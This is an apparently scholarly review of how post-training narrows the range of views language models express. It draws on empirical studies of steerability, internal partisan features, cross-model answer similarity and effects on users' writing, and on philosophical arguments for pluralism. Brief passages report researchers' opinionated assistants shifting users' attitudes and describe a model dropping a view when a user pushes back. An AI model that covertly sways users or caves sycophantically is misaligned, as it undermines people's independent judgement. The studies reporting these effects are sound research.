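Suppose a user asks a model to choose as someone who respects hierarchy would, and the model chooses to defend its view against the team leader. Dierking and colleagues call this a "won't" failure if the model can tell which answer expresses respect for hierarchy but doesn't give it. It is a "can't" failure if the model also picks the wrong answer when asked only which option shows more respect for hierarchy. A "can't" failure is more worrying because it could also affect a user who only wants an accurate account of what the other side believes.

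Most of the failures after SFT were "can't" failures. When a model failed to recognize the matching answers, it rarely followed the instructions either, and the two abilities declined together. Further training the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, which never asked them to adopt a position, restored both recognition and steerability. The models still defaulted to the trained side 90% of the time, as the last column of the table shows. Steerability also recovered on work and family questions, reaching 94% and 93%.

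So a developer may be able to keep a chosen default and still let users ask for other views. But the repair was uneven. The copy trained toward short-term orientation kept its default on only 35% of questions, and one copy trained on the achievement dimension gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from practice at a similar task, because recognition prompts resemble steering prompts.

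The models probably had not lost their knowledge of the opposing view, since they could still argue for it in free text and a small amount of training restored their ability to recognize it. A simpler explanation for their failure to identify it is that SFT taught them to pick the trained side whenever they saw two options, whatever the prompt asked. In that case, the failure would be specific to this test format.

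A second experiment supports that reading. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT test with Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposing majorities. Before training, Llama 3.1 gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time and recognized both groups' answers on only 13% of questions, which is worse than guessing. Training toward one group raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, so a loss of recognition doesn't fully explain the loss of steerability. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

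### Partisan structure inside an aligned model

These experiments are deliberately extreme. Each copy was trained on hundreds of questions in one format, and under SFT every reference answer supported the same side. Ordinary post-training mixes many tasks, sources and values, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe released models. A developer could create a milder version by accident, for instance by using a single teacher model that always took the same side of an issue. But Grief-Albert and colleagues found that ordinary post-training usually improved models' estimates of how people's opinions divide, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge about other views.

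Tam compared the internal activity of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with that of the Instruct version, which had gone through ordinary post-training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Earlier work had used a simple classifier to find a direction in these numbers that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The Instruct model could still distinguish the parties after post-training. Given one tweet from each, its scores along this direction put them in the right order 93.5% of the time.

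When given unfinished sentences, the base model took sides. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster". The Instruct model instead described the abortion debate and the Medicare for All proposal. Its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. This shows a narrower range, but it is unclear exactly what narrowed, because the classifier was trained using the Instruct model and the base model's scores can't be read directly as left or right.

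Tam then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many simpler features, and identified five that corresponded to political talking points. On the 84 prompts, they were active only occasionally in the base model and never in the Instruct model. Artificially adding one of these features changed what the base model wrote. With a feature for attacks on Joe Biden added, it called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally.

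Tam concludes that alignment cut the connection from the model's partisan structure to its text. That conclusion is too strong, because Tam's earlier work reversed the Instruct model's stance by pushing its internal numbers along the whole partisan direction. A weakened connection would fit both results. The evidence also comes from one small model, and other companies' training may work differently.

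Tam's finding that partisan structure survives is compatible with the recognition failures that Dierking and colleagues found. A model can carry information internally that it fails to use when it chooses between A and B, and the quick recovery after recognition training would be expected if the information were still there. The two studies also examined different kinds of training, since the Instruct model gave a balanced description by default and the CDEval copies gave one side. Neither study directly tested the link between internal information and the model's answers. Tam didn't ask the Instruct model to argue for a party, and Dierking and colleagues didn't look inside the collapsed models for the view they no longer chose.

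## Similar answers from different models, and the effect on their users

A user who gets a one-sided answer about compulsory voting can ask another company's model, but this helps little if most models default to the same answer. Studies that compare models find that different models' answers are usually more alike than different people's, though these studies mainly use creative and everyday prompts rather than contested questions.

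### A hundred open-ended questions

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 questions with no single right answer from real conversations with chatbots. They sorted the questions into six broad categories and 17 narrower ones, and a question could belong to several. Creative writing accounts for 58.0% of the questions, explanations of concepts for 23.6%, hypothetical scenarios for 22.2%, and brainstorming for 15.2%.

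The researchers then took 100 of these questions and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models even wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

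The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, while the rest used many rarer images. The river metaphor was therefore even more dominant than it appeared in the plot. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it is a poor guide to how similar models are in general.

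Their more serious objection is that any two answers to the same question share a topic, some vocabulary and often a format, so their similarity scores are fairly high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original study, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers therefore passed 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. This effect is real, but much smaller than a comparison with answers to unrelated questions suggests, because those score only about 0.11. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same questions would be.

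### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave the same creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork. Scored one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more similar to one another. This gap fell by about half when the researchers compared only one-word uses, so part of it came from the form of the answers.

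*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages with existing answers from volunteers, typically three people per prompt. The models' answers were more alike than the volunteers' in every language except Basque. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. By this measure, switching models recovers about half of the variety that a user loses by consulting one model instead of several people. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could make them look more similar. Cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between a single model and the volunteers, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat that check for different models.

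One-word answers can be compared without a measure of similarity. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For a human comparison, Parikh used only the first item on each list from older research in which American students listed members of similar categories.

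| Study | Measure | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and Kenett | Average distance between lists of uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Davey and colleagues | Average similarity between answers to a prompt | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Parikh | Effective number of one-word answers, with one vote per model | 2.2 | 8.9 |

All three comparisons had the same result, although they used different measures and different people. But people aren't always more varied than models. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models almost never named it. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, but several recent Claude models moved away from them.

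Most models name the oak, which leaves nobody worse off and doesn't show that they agree about compulsory voting. Five of the six robust models in the study by Weeber and colleagues leaned left on average, which is some evidence of shared political defaults. But none of these three studies compares the range of models' views on contested questions with the range of people's views.

### Valid answers that no model gives

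Some valid answers are missing from every model's output. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers. They measure it by coverage, the share of known valid answers that the model gives across repeated samples.

Researchers asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist, and compared the names with lists on Wikipedia. Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people listed, depending on the profession. The researchers also asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs, but the models usually repeated Euclid's, and several known strategies never appeared.

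A model may still give an answer on request that it never gives by default. In ten ordinary attempts, models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Every model gave more when the user asked for several people at once or kept asking for someone else. But models also repeated names that the user had ruled out, and some gave many invalid ones.

Low coverage of a Wikipedia list is not in itself a defect, because the lists include many people whom few readers would call well known. Kirsten and colleagues also didn't ask people the same question, and a thousand people asked to name a famous physicist might often say Einstein too. The proofs are a better reason for concern, because a student who doesn't know that another proof exists has no reason to ask for it.

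### The same question in another format

Programs that call a language model often ask for the answer in JSON, a format that puts each piece of data in a labelled field. Parikh found in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) that this request alone can make models' answers more alike. Parikh repeated 31 of the one-word prompts and changed only the requested format. For "Pick a word", the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% in ordinary chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

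In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer stayed the same. Across all the prompts, a typical answer became about 16% more probable, judged by how often the other models gave it. XML, another format that programs use, had nearly the same effect. YAML and CSV, two other data formats, had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied. The effect differed widely between models, and only six of the 44 changed by a statistically significant amount on their own.

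Each model had the same training whatever format the user requested, so measurements in chat can understate how uniform its answers are inside other software. Parikh suspects that the narrowing comes largely from training models to use software tools, because they learn to respond to those tools in JSON or XML. The narrowing could matter when a program uses many model answers to recommend books or simulate a survey, but it does no harm when the program needs one correct value, such as a date from an invoice.

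### Why different models choose the same answer

Models could become alike because they learn from the same web pages, one another's outputs or the same preference data, or because they have similar training objectives. Similar objectives alone can't explain why models give the same answers. Preference training can turn a 60% majority into nearly all of a model's answers, but one model could end up with answer A and another with answer B. For both to end up with A, they need a similar starting preference or similar data.

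*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) provides evidence that the preference often exists before post-training. The researchers had three base models from different developers complete metaphors after an opening typical of an assistant, "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The most common image for doubt was a shadow in all three models, and the most common image for language was a bridge. Without this opening, the answers varied more.

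Parikh found a similar pattern in four base models, two of which were also in that study. Among the few answers that the 105 models gave most often, each base model ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the larger Olmo 3 model, supervised fine-tuning left this ranking unchanged but made the model output the favourite much more often. Part of that increase came from the model learning to give one-word answers. A word's frequency in ordinary text explains little, since choosing words by frequency would give the favourite an average share of 12%, not the 63% observed.

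These tests can show whether models became similar in pretraining or post-training, but not whether human or model-written text caused the similarity. Web pages increasingly contain the output of earlier models, so two base models may share a favourite answer because both learned it from ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on the same model's output can also make models alike. In the experiment described earlier, a classifier could barely tell two base models apart after both were fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues. How much training on model-written text contributes to the similarity of commercial models is unknown, because their developers rarely publish the training data.

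Comparisons of released models offer only indirect evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. These traits tend to occur together and often come with shared training data. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. By contrast, Wenger and Kenett found that five Llama models were hardly more alike than seven models from different developers, but the comparison was too small to detect even a substantial difference.

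Shared preference data could matter because a small bias in a reward can have a large effect on a model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, and compared them with scores from reward models, judge models and language models' own probabilities. All three kinds of score agreed less well with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect scorer, because there is little difference to predict between almost equally good answers, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary widely. The result suggests that the scorers' preferences among equally good answers may be arbitrary, though it doesn't show that different scorers share them. Developers who use the same scorer would pass the same arbitrary preferences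 on to their models.

Other evidence suggests that preference data is not the main source of similarity, at least in open models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two families on identical preference data, and the two families still gave their highest scores to different words. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Parikh tested, preference training and reinforcement learning added little to the similarity already present after fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, they slightly reduced it.

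Later training can also make a model's answers less conventional. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2's answers were on average only about a third as probable as V3-0324's, judged by the answers other models gave. Much of that difference disappeared when V3.2 always gave its most probable answer, so the later training had mainly widened the range of answers it sampled.

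None of these studies separates all four causes. That would require comparing models with different pretraining text but identical post-training, and vice versa. The evidence best supports a combination in which pretraining makes similar answers the most likely ones across models, and fine-tuning makes the models give those answers more often.

### Adding one reference answer

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* also directly tests how a single reference answer can affect one model. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. This was enough to reveal which images the model used most often for time, doubt, language and nostalgia, while its images for hope varied more. They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each of the five topics and sampled 100 answers per topic.

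When the extra metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model didn't adopt deliberately implausible metaphors about food at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river more often than to anything else.

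The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared preference but can't introduce one. Their follow-up test contradicts the second part, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after five to seven copies. The experiment also covers only one small model, and a reasonable minority view is unlikely to be as strange to a model as the sandwich metaphor.

Even so, the result complicates the earlier account of memorization. By that account, training for 15 epochs, as the researchers did, should lead a model to repeat whatever answer the developer stored. However, they kept the checkpoint whose answers a reward model scored highest, which may have come from early in training. If the pattern holds more widely, a single reference has much more effect when it matches an answer the model was already likely to give. A selected reference would then strengthen the majority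 answer, while one randomly sampled minority answer might change little unless similar examples appeared elsewhere in the data.

### Writing with an assistant

Uniform answers could make people's work more uniform, and early experiments found that they did. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several of them. Padmakumar and He found that different authors' argumentative essays became more alike when they wrote with an instruction-tuned model. According to *PersonaMail* (2026), the essays lost variety in both words and ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, mentioned at the start, short stories also became more alike. In a brainstorming study by Anderson and colleagues, users' ideas became more alike across the group, while each user felt more productive.

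These experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and most gave every participant the same assistant. Using different assistants might preserve more variety, but perhaps not much more, given how similar the models are. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which people's writing converged in style even when they used models from different companies.

Newer work helps explain how an assistant's ideas end up in people's texts. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who received suggestions at the cursor as they typed spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's, which the paper calls "reactive writing". This could narrow a group's ideas even if every writer rejected the bad suggestions, because they would all start from similar material.

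People also change little of what an assistant writes for them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested 1,501 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race. Each participant rated their agreement with three political statements, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor.

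People also differ in how much they rely on an assistant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites research in which students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to a model's text, while those who struggled were more likely to use it unchanged. A model's default might therefore affect some groups' writing far more than others'.

A text can also lose traces of its author while keeping its ideas. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers had one model rewrite scientific abstracts, which made it harder to identify the authors' native languages. They call this an upper bound on the effect, since real authors use different tools and often rewrite only parts of a text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* summarizes a larger study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that models made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed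 the same.

### When opinions change too

Similar texts don't show that their writers have come to agree. The British participants had recorded their opinions before a model wrote anything, so those who left its paragraph unedited may only have found it good enough. To find out whether an assistant changes people's beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think after using it and compare their answers with those of people who haven't used it.

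*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a social media post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that argued it is, others had one that argued it isn't, and a control group wrote without help. *Reactive Writers* summarizes this line of research as showing that a biased assistant can shift both the opinions in people's texts and the attitudes they report afterwards. The control group makes the experiment much stronger evidence of changed opinions than any comparison of texts. But the researchers deliberately set the assistants to take sides, and the views people report just after a writing task may not last.

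Persuasion doesn't necessarily make a society more uniform. Suppose an assistant that argues for A wins over one in ten of the people who support B. If everyone uses it, a population split 60/40 becomes 64/36, and the effective number of opinions falls from 1.92 to 1.85. If half the population instead uses an equally persuasive assistant that argues for B, and supporters of both views are spread evenly between the two assistants, the split becomes 59/41. People change their minds in both cases, but the population loses variety only when the assistants agree. Similarity between models therefore matters more for public opinion than the bias of any single model.

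None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on a single reference answer. The essay experiment comes closest, because Parikh reports that it traced the loss of variety to the aligned model, but alignment involves many changes besides the number of reference answers. Among recent designs, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) instead compares writers who have no assistant, one general assistant or two specialized ones, and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies the stage at which a person contributes to a text that AI otherwise writes. To isolate the effect of the reference answers, researchers would have to train two assistants that differ only in how many answers each prompt had, or in how the developer chose them. They would then give each assistant to a separate group and compare what people write and what they believe afterwards.

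## Which differences between answers ought to survive training

Measuring variety can show that a model gives fewer different answers than people do, but not which of the missing answers are worth restoring. It is an improvement if a model stops naming Milan as the capital of Italy, but it may not be if the model stops presenting the case against compulsory voting. Explaining the difference requires a reason for valuing disagreement. Philosophers have offered several, and they don't all have the same implications for how a model should answer.

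### Mill's argument from fallibility

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). People have to act on their beliefs, but Mill thinks confidence in a belief is justified only while others are free to contest it, because people correct their errors through discussion as well as experience. He argues that someone who silences an opinion claims to be infallible, since they decide the question for everyone else.

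Mill gives four reasons for letting people hear an unpopular opinion. First, it may be true. Second, even if it is false, it may contain part of the truth that the popular opinion leaves out, which Mill considers more common. Third, even if the popular opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. Fourth, they may eventually forget what it means. The last two reasons are the most awkward for a developer because they apply even if the reference answer is right.

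Mill was writing about governments and a public that punish dissent. A developer who stores only answer A punishes nobody, and people who support B can still publish, so his argument against coercion doesn't apply directly. But Mill also thought open conflict between parts of the truth did less damage than "the quiet suppression of half of it", and a default answer that reaches enough readers could cause such suppression without any ban.

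Two of Mill's remarks imply that a fair share of B is not enough. On the great practical questions of politics, he says that whichever side is currently in the minority deserves encouragement. He also says that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and argues as well as possible, because learning them from one's own teachers is not enough. A balanced essay from a single model is uncomfortably close to the teacher's summary. However, where no real opponents exist, Mill wants people to imagine them and supply their strongest arguments, and a model that argues for B as strongly as possible on request could help.

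### Rawls and Berlin on why careful people disagree

Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as people improved, but the American political philosopher John Rawls didn't expect free societies to converge on the deepest questions. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) describes conflict between reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines as the normal result of free institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that these questions are hard, and that conscientious people answer them differently because of their upbringing, class, occupation and other experience. Rawls called these obstacles to agreement the "burdens of judgment".

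If Rawls is right, a developer misreads the data by treating the answers of a 40% minority that has thought carefully about a question as errors. But Rawls was mainly concerned with laws, which coerce everyone. His rules about the reasons people may offer apply to judges, officials and candidates, not to the media or the wider culture, where he wanted full and open discussion. A chatbot's answer is usually more like a newspaper article than a law, so Rawls's explanation of disagreement applies to most models more directly than his rules for officials do.

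Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, traced disagreement to values themselves. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) holds that people can pursue many different values, though not infinitely many, and that these values are objective because they are part of being human. Someone who doesn't share a value can still understand why another person would pursue it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses Berlin's view to object to current training methods. If liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, there are no correct weights for a developer to approximate when adding them into a total to maximize. A reward model's single score depends on a common measure. The paper extends the objection to models trained on written principles, since somebody still has to decide which principle takes priority in a particular case.

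The objection doesn't apply when one policy does worse than another on liberty, equality and everything else that anyone values. A developer can reject the worse policy without weighing one value against another. Berlin's view is a reason to keep the answers that remain after such comparisons, each of which does better than its rivals in some respect.

### Fairness to people whose views a model drops

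Mill defends minority views because everyone can learn from them, but the minority may also have its own reason to object. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that can't depart from one set of values is less useful to people who don't share them, and the problem grows if every available model has the same defaults.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a simulated job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, an applicant would get no interview with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the gap doesn't measure unfairness. It does show that many separate decision-makers protect people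 much less when they judge alike.

Fairness to a minority can conflict with average satisfaction. Suppose supporters of A rate a one-sided essay for A at 1 and supporters of B rate it at 0.1, while everyone rates a balanced essay at 0.6. With a 60/40 split, the one-sided essay has the higher average, 0.64. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining such ratings:

overall score = [average of rating^(1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − α))

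At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α rises, the least satisfied people count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. (At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

| Weight on the least satisfied | One-sided essay | Balanced essay |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Moderate (α = 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total (α → ∞) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A developer can't determine from the ratings which α to use. The formula also assumes that different people's ratings are comparable, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

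### Where variety has a weaker claim

Mill exempts mathematics from the need to hear opposing views, because "all the argument is on one side". For example, 196 has nine divisors, and no one needs to hear a case for eight. He doesn't exempt natural science, where a student should learn why the theory that the Sun circles the Earth failed. That is a reason for a model to explain the rejected theory, but not to assert it in one answer out of ten.

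Giving competing views equal space can also mislead. If 95 of 100 specialists accept one explanation of a disease and five accept another, an answer that gives each explanation a paragraph misrepresents the evidence even if every sentence is true. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest stating how much support each view has, though they noted in 2024 that models did this badly.

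A model that copies a population's opinions will repeat a harmful one as often as people hold it. Mill argued against suppressing opinions as dangerous, because whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and people need to debate that as much as they need to debate whether it is true. His argument is persuasive for opinions such as the case for legalizing a drug, but it has little force for instructions for making a nerve agent, which aren't an opinion.

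Developers need some way to decide the cases in between. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people's preferences are evidence about how a model should behave but not the final standard, and that developers need a procedure for separating legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. It offers Rawls's *reflective equilibrium* as a model. In this method, one adjusts judgements about particular cases, general principles and background theories until they fit together. This would make a developer's decisions more coherent, but two careful developers could still end up with different lists of acceptable views.

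Someone who asks whether to lend money to a brother who gambles wants good advice, not the opinion of a random person, who may be careless or cruel. The study of Reddit advice found that raters preferred a model with a narrow range of approaches to models that imitated the human range. An adviser needs variety because people's situations differ and because one situation may have several good responses, but neither reason supports keeping bad responses.

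### Whether one reference could be the moral truth

Many philosophers believe that moral questions have true answers. If they are right, and exactly one answer to the voting question is true, a single reference could be correct, and people who disagree with it would be mistaken in the same way as people who name Milan. A developer would need to establish much more than this before training on a single reference.

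A question may have more than one right answer. Berlin held that values are objective and still conflict. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) similarly argues that morality is objective but that several decisions can be reasonable within a bounded moral space. Its example is the allocation of scarce resources. If two hospitals use different defensible rules to allocate too few organs, neither is necessarily wrong. A reference answer that describes one rule is correct, but it may not be the only correct answer, just as a theorem can have several valid proofs.

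If a question has only one right answer, the developer has to know what it is. A majority vote can't establish that because, as Mill observes, every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. If the developer does know the answer, Mill's third ground still applies, because readers who receive only the conclusion won't understand the reasons for it. A single reference answer could meet this last concern by stating its conclusion and then giving the best case against it.

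Denying that there are moral truths doesn't strengthen the case for variety. If moral views were only tastes, losing one would disappoint the people who liked it, but nobody would lose an insight. Berlin argues that toleration follows from his pluralism and not from relativism, which leaves people whose values clash with nothing to say to each other. Variety matters most where there is something to get right but nobody can be sure they have done so. That uncertainty varies by question, and a developer can be far more confident that slavery is wrong than that voting should be compulsory.

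### Why agreement among models is weak evidence of truth

If models from several companies all favour A, a developer might take their agreement as a sign that A is right. This reasoning resembles a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that the theorem assumes every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for panels of annotators.

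How strongly agreement among models supports an answer depends on whether they judged independently. Suppose A and B start out equally likely to be true, ten models are each right 60% of the time, and all ten choose A. If they judged independently, the odds in favour of A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If they all repeated one source, their ten answers provide no more evidence than one.

| How the ten models reached their answers | Chance that their unanimous answer is right |
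|---|---|
| Independently | 98% |
| 10% chance that all repeated one source, otherwise independently | 62% |
| All repeated one source | 60% |

Even a small risk of copying greatly weakens agreement between models as evidence that their answer is right. Ten independent models would all be right less than 1% of the time, but ten copies always agree, so unanimity is a sign of a shared source.

Voters can lose their independence without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods as common causes that make people right or wrong together. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails for this reason in typical courtrooms and many expert panels. Adding jurors helps the group interpret the evidence correctly, but it can't help if the evidence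 is misleading. Separately trained models are in a similar position because they learn from much of the same web text and go through similar preference training.

Different language models often make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they appear, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated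 errors without sharing any information.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise the more general doubt that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When the researchers allowed for each question's difficulty and each model's ability, most of the excess agreement on two leaderboards disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share data and design, those models appeared unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as hard. The similarity appeared when the researchers added other companies' models. They therefore can't tell whether the leaderboard models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect it.

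For someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer, this dispute matters less than it seems, because a misleading question can also lead all the models to the same error. If the question lowers each model's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of 101 models will be right only 2% of the time, even if the models are otherwise independent.

The argument is even weaker on moral questions. Condorcet's theorem applies only where an answer can be right or wrong, so anyone who cites the models' agreement on compulsory voting assumes that the question has a true answer. They also need to show that models are more often right than wrong about such questions, which nobody can check against an answer key.

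### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

These arguments support different kinds of variety. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, and each requires someone to make a choice first.

In its strict form, *Overton pluralism* requires a model to give all the reasonable answers to every question, either in several responses or in one that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

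*Steerable pluralism* needs a list of perspectives, such as political philosophies, cultures or particular values. For any question, the response must be consistent with the requested perspective or follow from it.

*Distributional pluralism* needs a population whose proportions the model should match.

The table applies the definitions to the voting question and to a factual one, whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Suppose 60% of people support compulsory voting and 40% oppose it, and 60% know the wall can't be seen from the Moon while 40% believe it can.

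| Kind of pluralism | Should a state make voting compulsory? | Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every answer sets out the reasonable positions | Every answer says no, if the window excludes the myth |
| Steerable | Argues as a libertarian or a supporter of civic duty when asked | Says yes only when asked to speak as someone who believes the myth |
| Distributional | Supports it in 60 answers out of 100 and opposes it in 40 | Says no in 60 answers out of 100 and yes in 40 |

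Distributional pluralism gives an absurd result when a user wants to know about the wall, but the right one when a researcher is simulating a survey of popular beliefs. The "if" in the Overton row is needed because Sorensen and colleagues count wide popular support as enough to make an answer reasonable. Read literally, their definition admits popular myths. They probably don't intend this, since they introduce the idea for questions without an established correct answer, but a developer implementing the definition would have to exclude such myths.

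Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions. The simplest conflict is between balanced essays and a 60/40 mix of one-sided ones. The definitions conflict more sharply over rare or unreasonable views. A reasonable view held by 2% of people belongs in every Overton answer but in only one distributional answer in 50. An unreasonable view held by 30% belongs in no Overton answer but in 30% of distributional answers.

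Steerability conflicts with the other two less often, because it concerns only prompts that name a perspective. A developer could make balanced essays the default, one-sided arguments available on request, and proportional sampling available to survey researchers. That arrangement violates the Overton definition as written, which covers every question, but it seems to serve each purpose better than applying one rule everywhere. Mill would have reason to like it too, since a reader could read the balanced essay and then ask for a committed argument for one side.

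*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that no property of a model's distribution of answers is enough. It reads Berlin, Rawls and the philosopher Bernard Williams as holding that conflicts of value should be visible while people deliberate, which depends on how a conversation goes. A model could set out both sides of the voting question and then abandon one as soon as the user pushes back, yet its first answers would fully satisfy the Overton condition. The objection is a good reason to test whole conversations, though a model that doesn't mention B at first is unlikely to defend it later.

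### Who decides which views are reasonable

Before a model can present every reasonable view, someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, and keeping those that reach a minimum level of support or pass some other filter. They also allow top-down restrictions, such as safety rules. The choices made at each step affect which views are included. With a 5% threshold, a view that 4% of people hold counts as unreasonable, but it might count as reasonable if the survey were run in another country.

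Rawls uses the word "reasonable" quite differently. He calls citizens reasonable if they offer others fair terms of cooperation and honestly think that others could accept those terms as free and equal people. This is his *criterion of reciprocity*. It excludes slavery, the denial of religious liberty and the denial of votes to women, however popular they are. It also admits the doctrine of a tiny religious community that respects everyone else's rights. A popularity threshold can give the opposite answer in both cases, so a developer who uses one is not applying Rawls's standard, even if they borrow his vocabulary.

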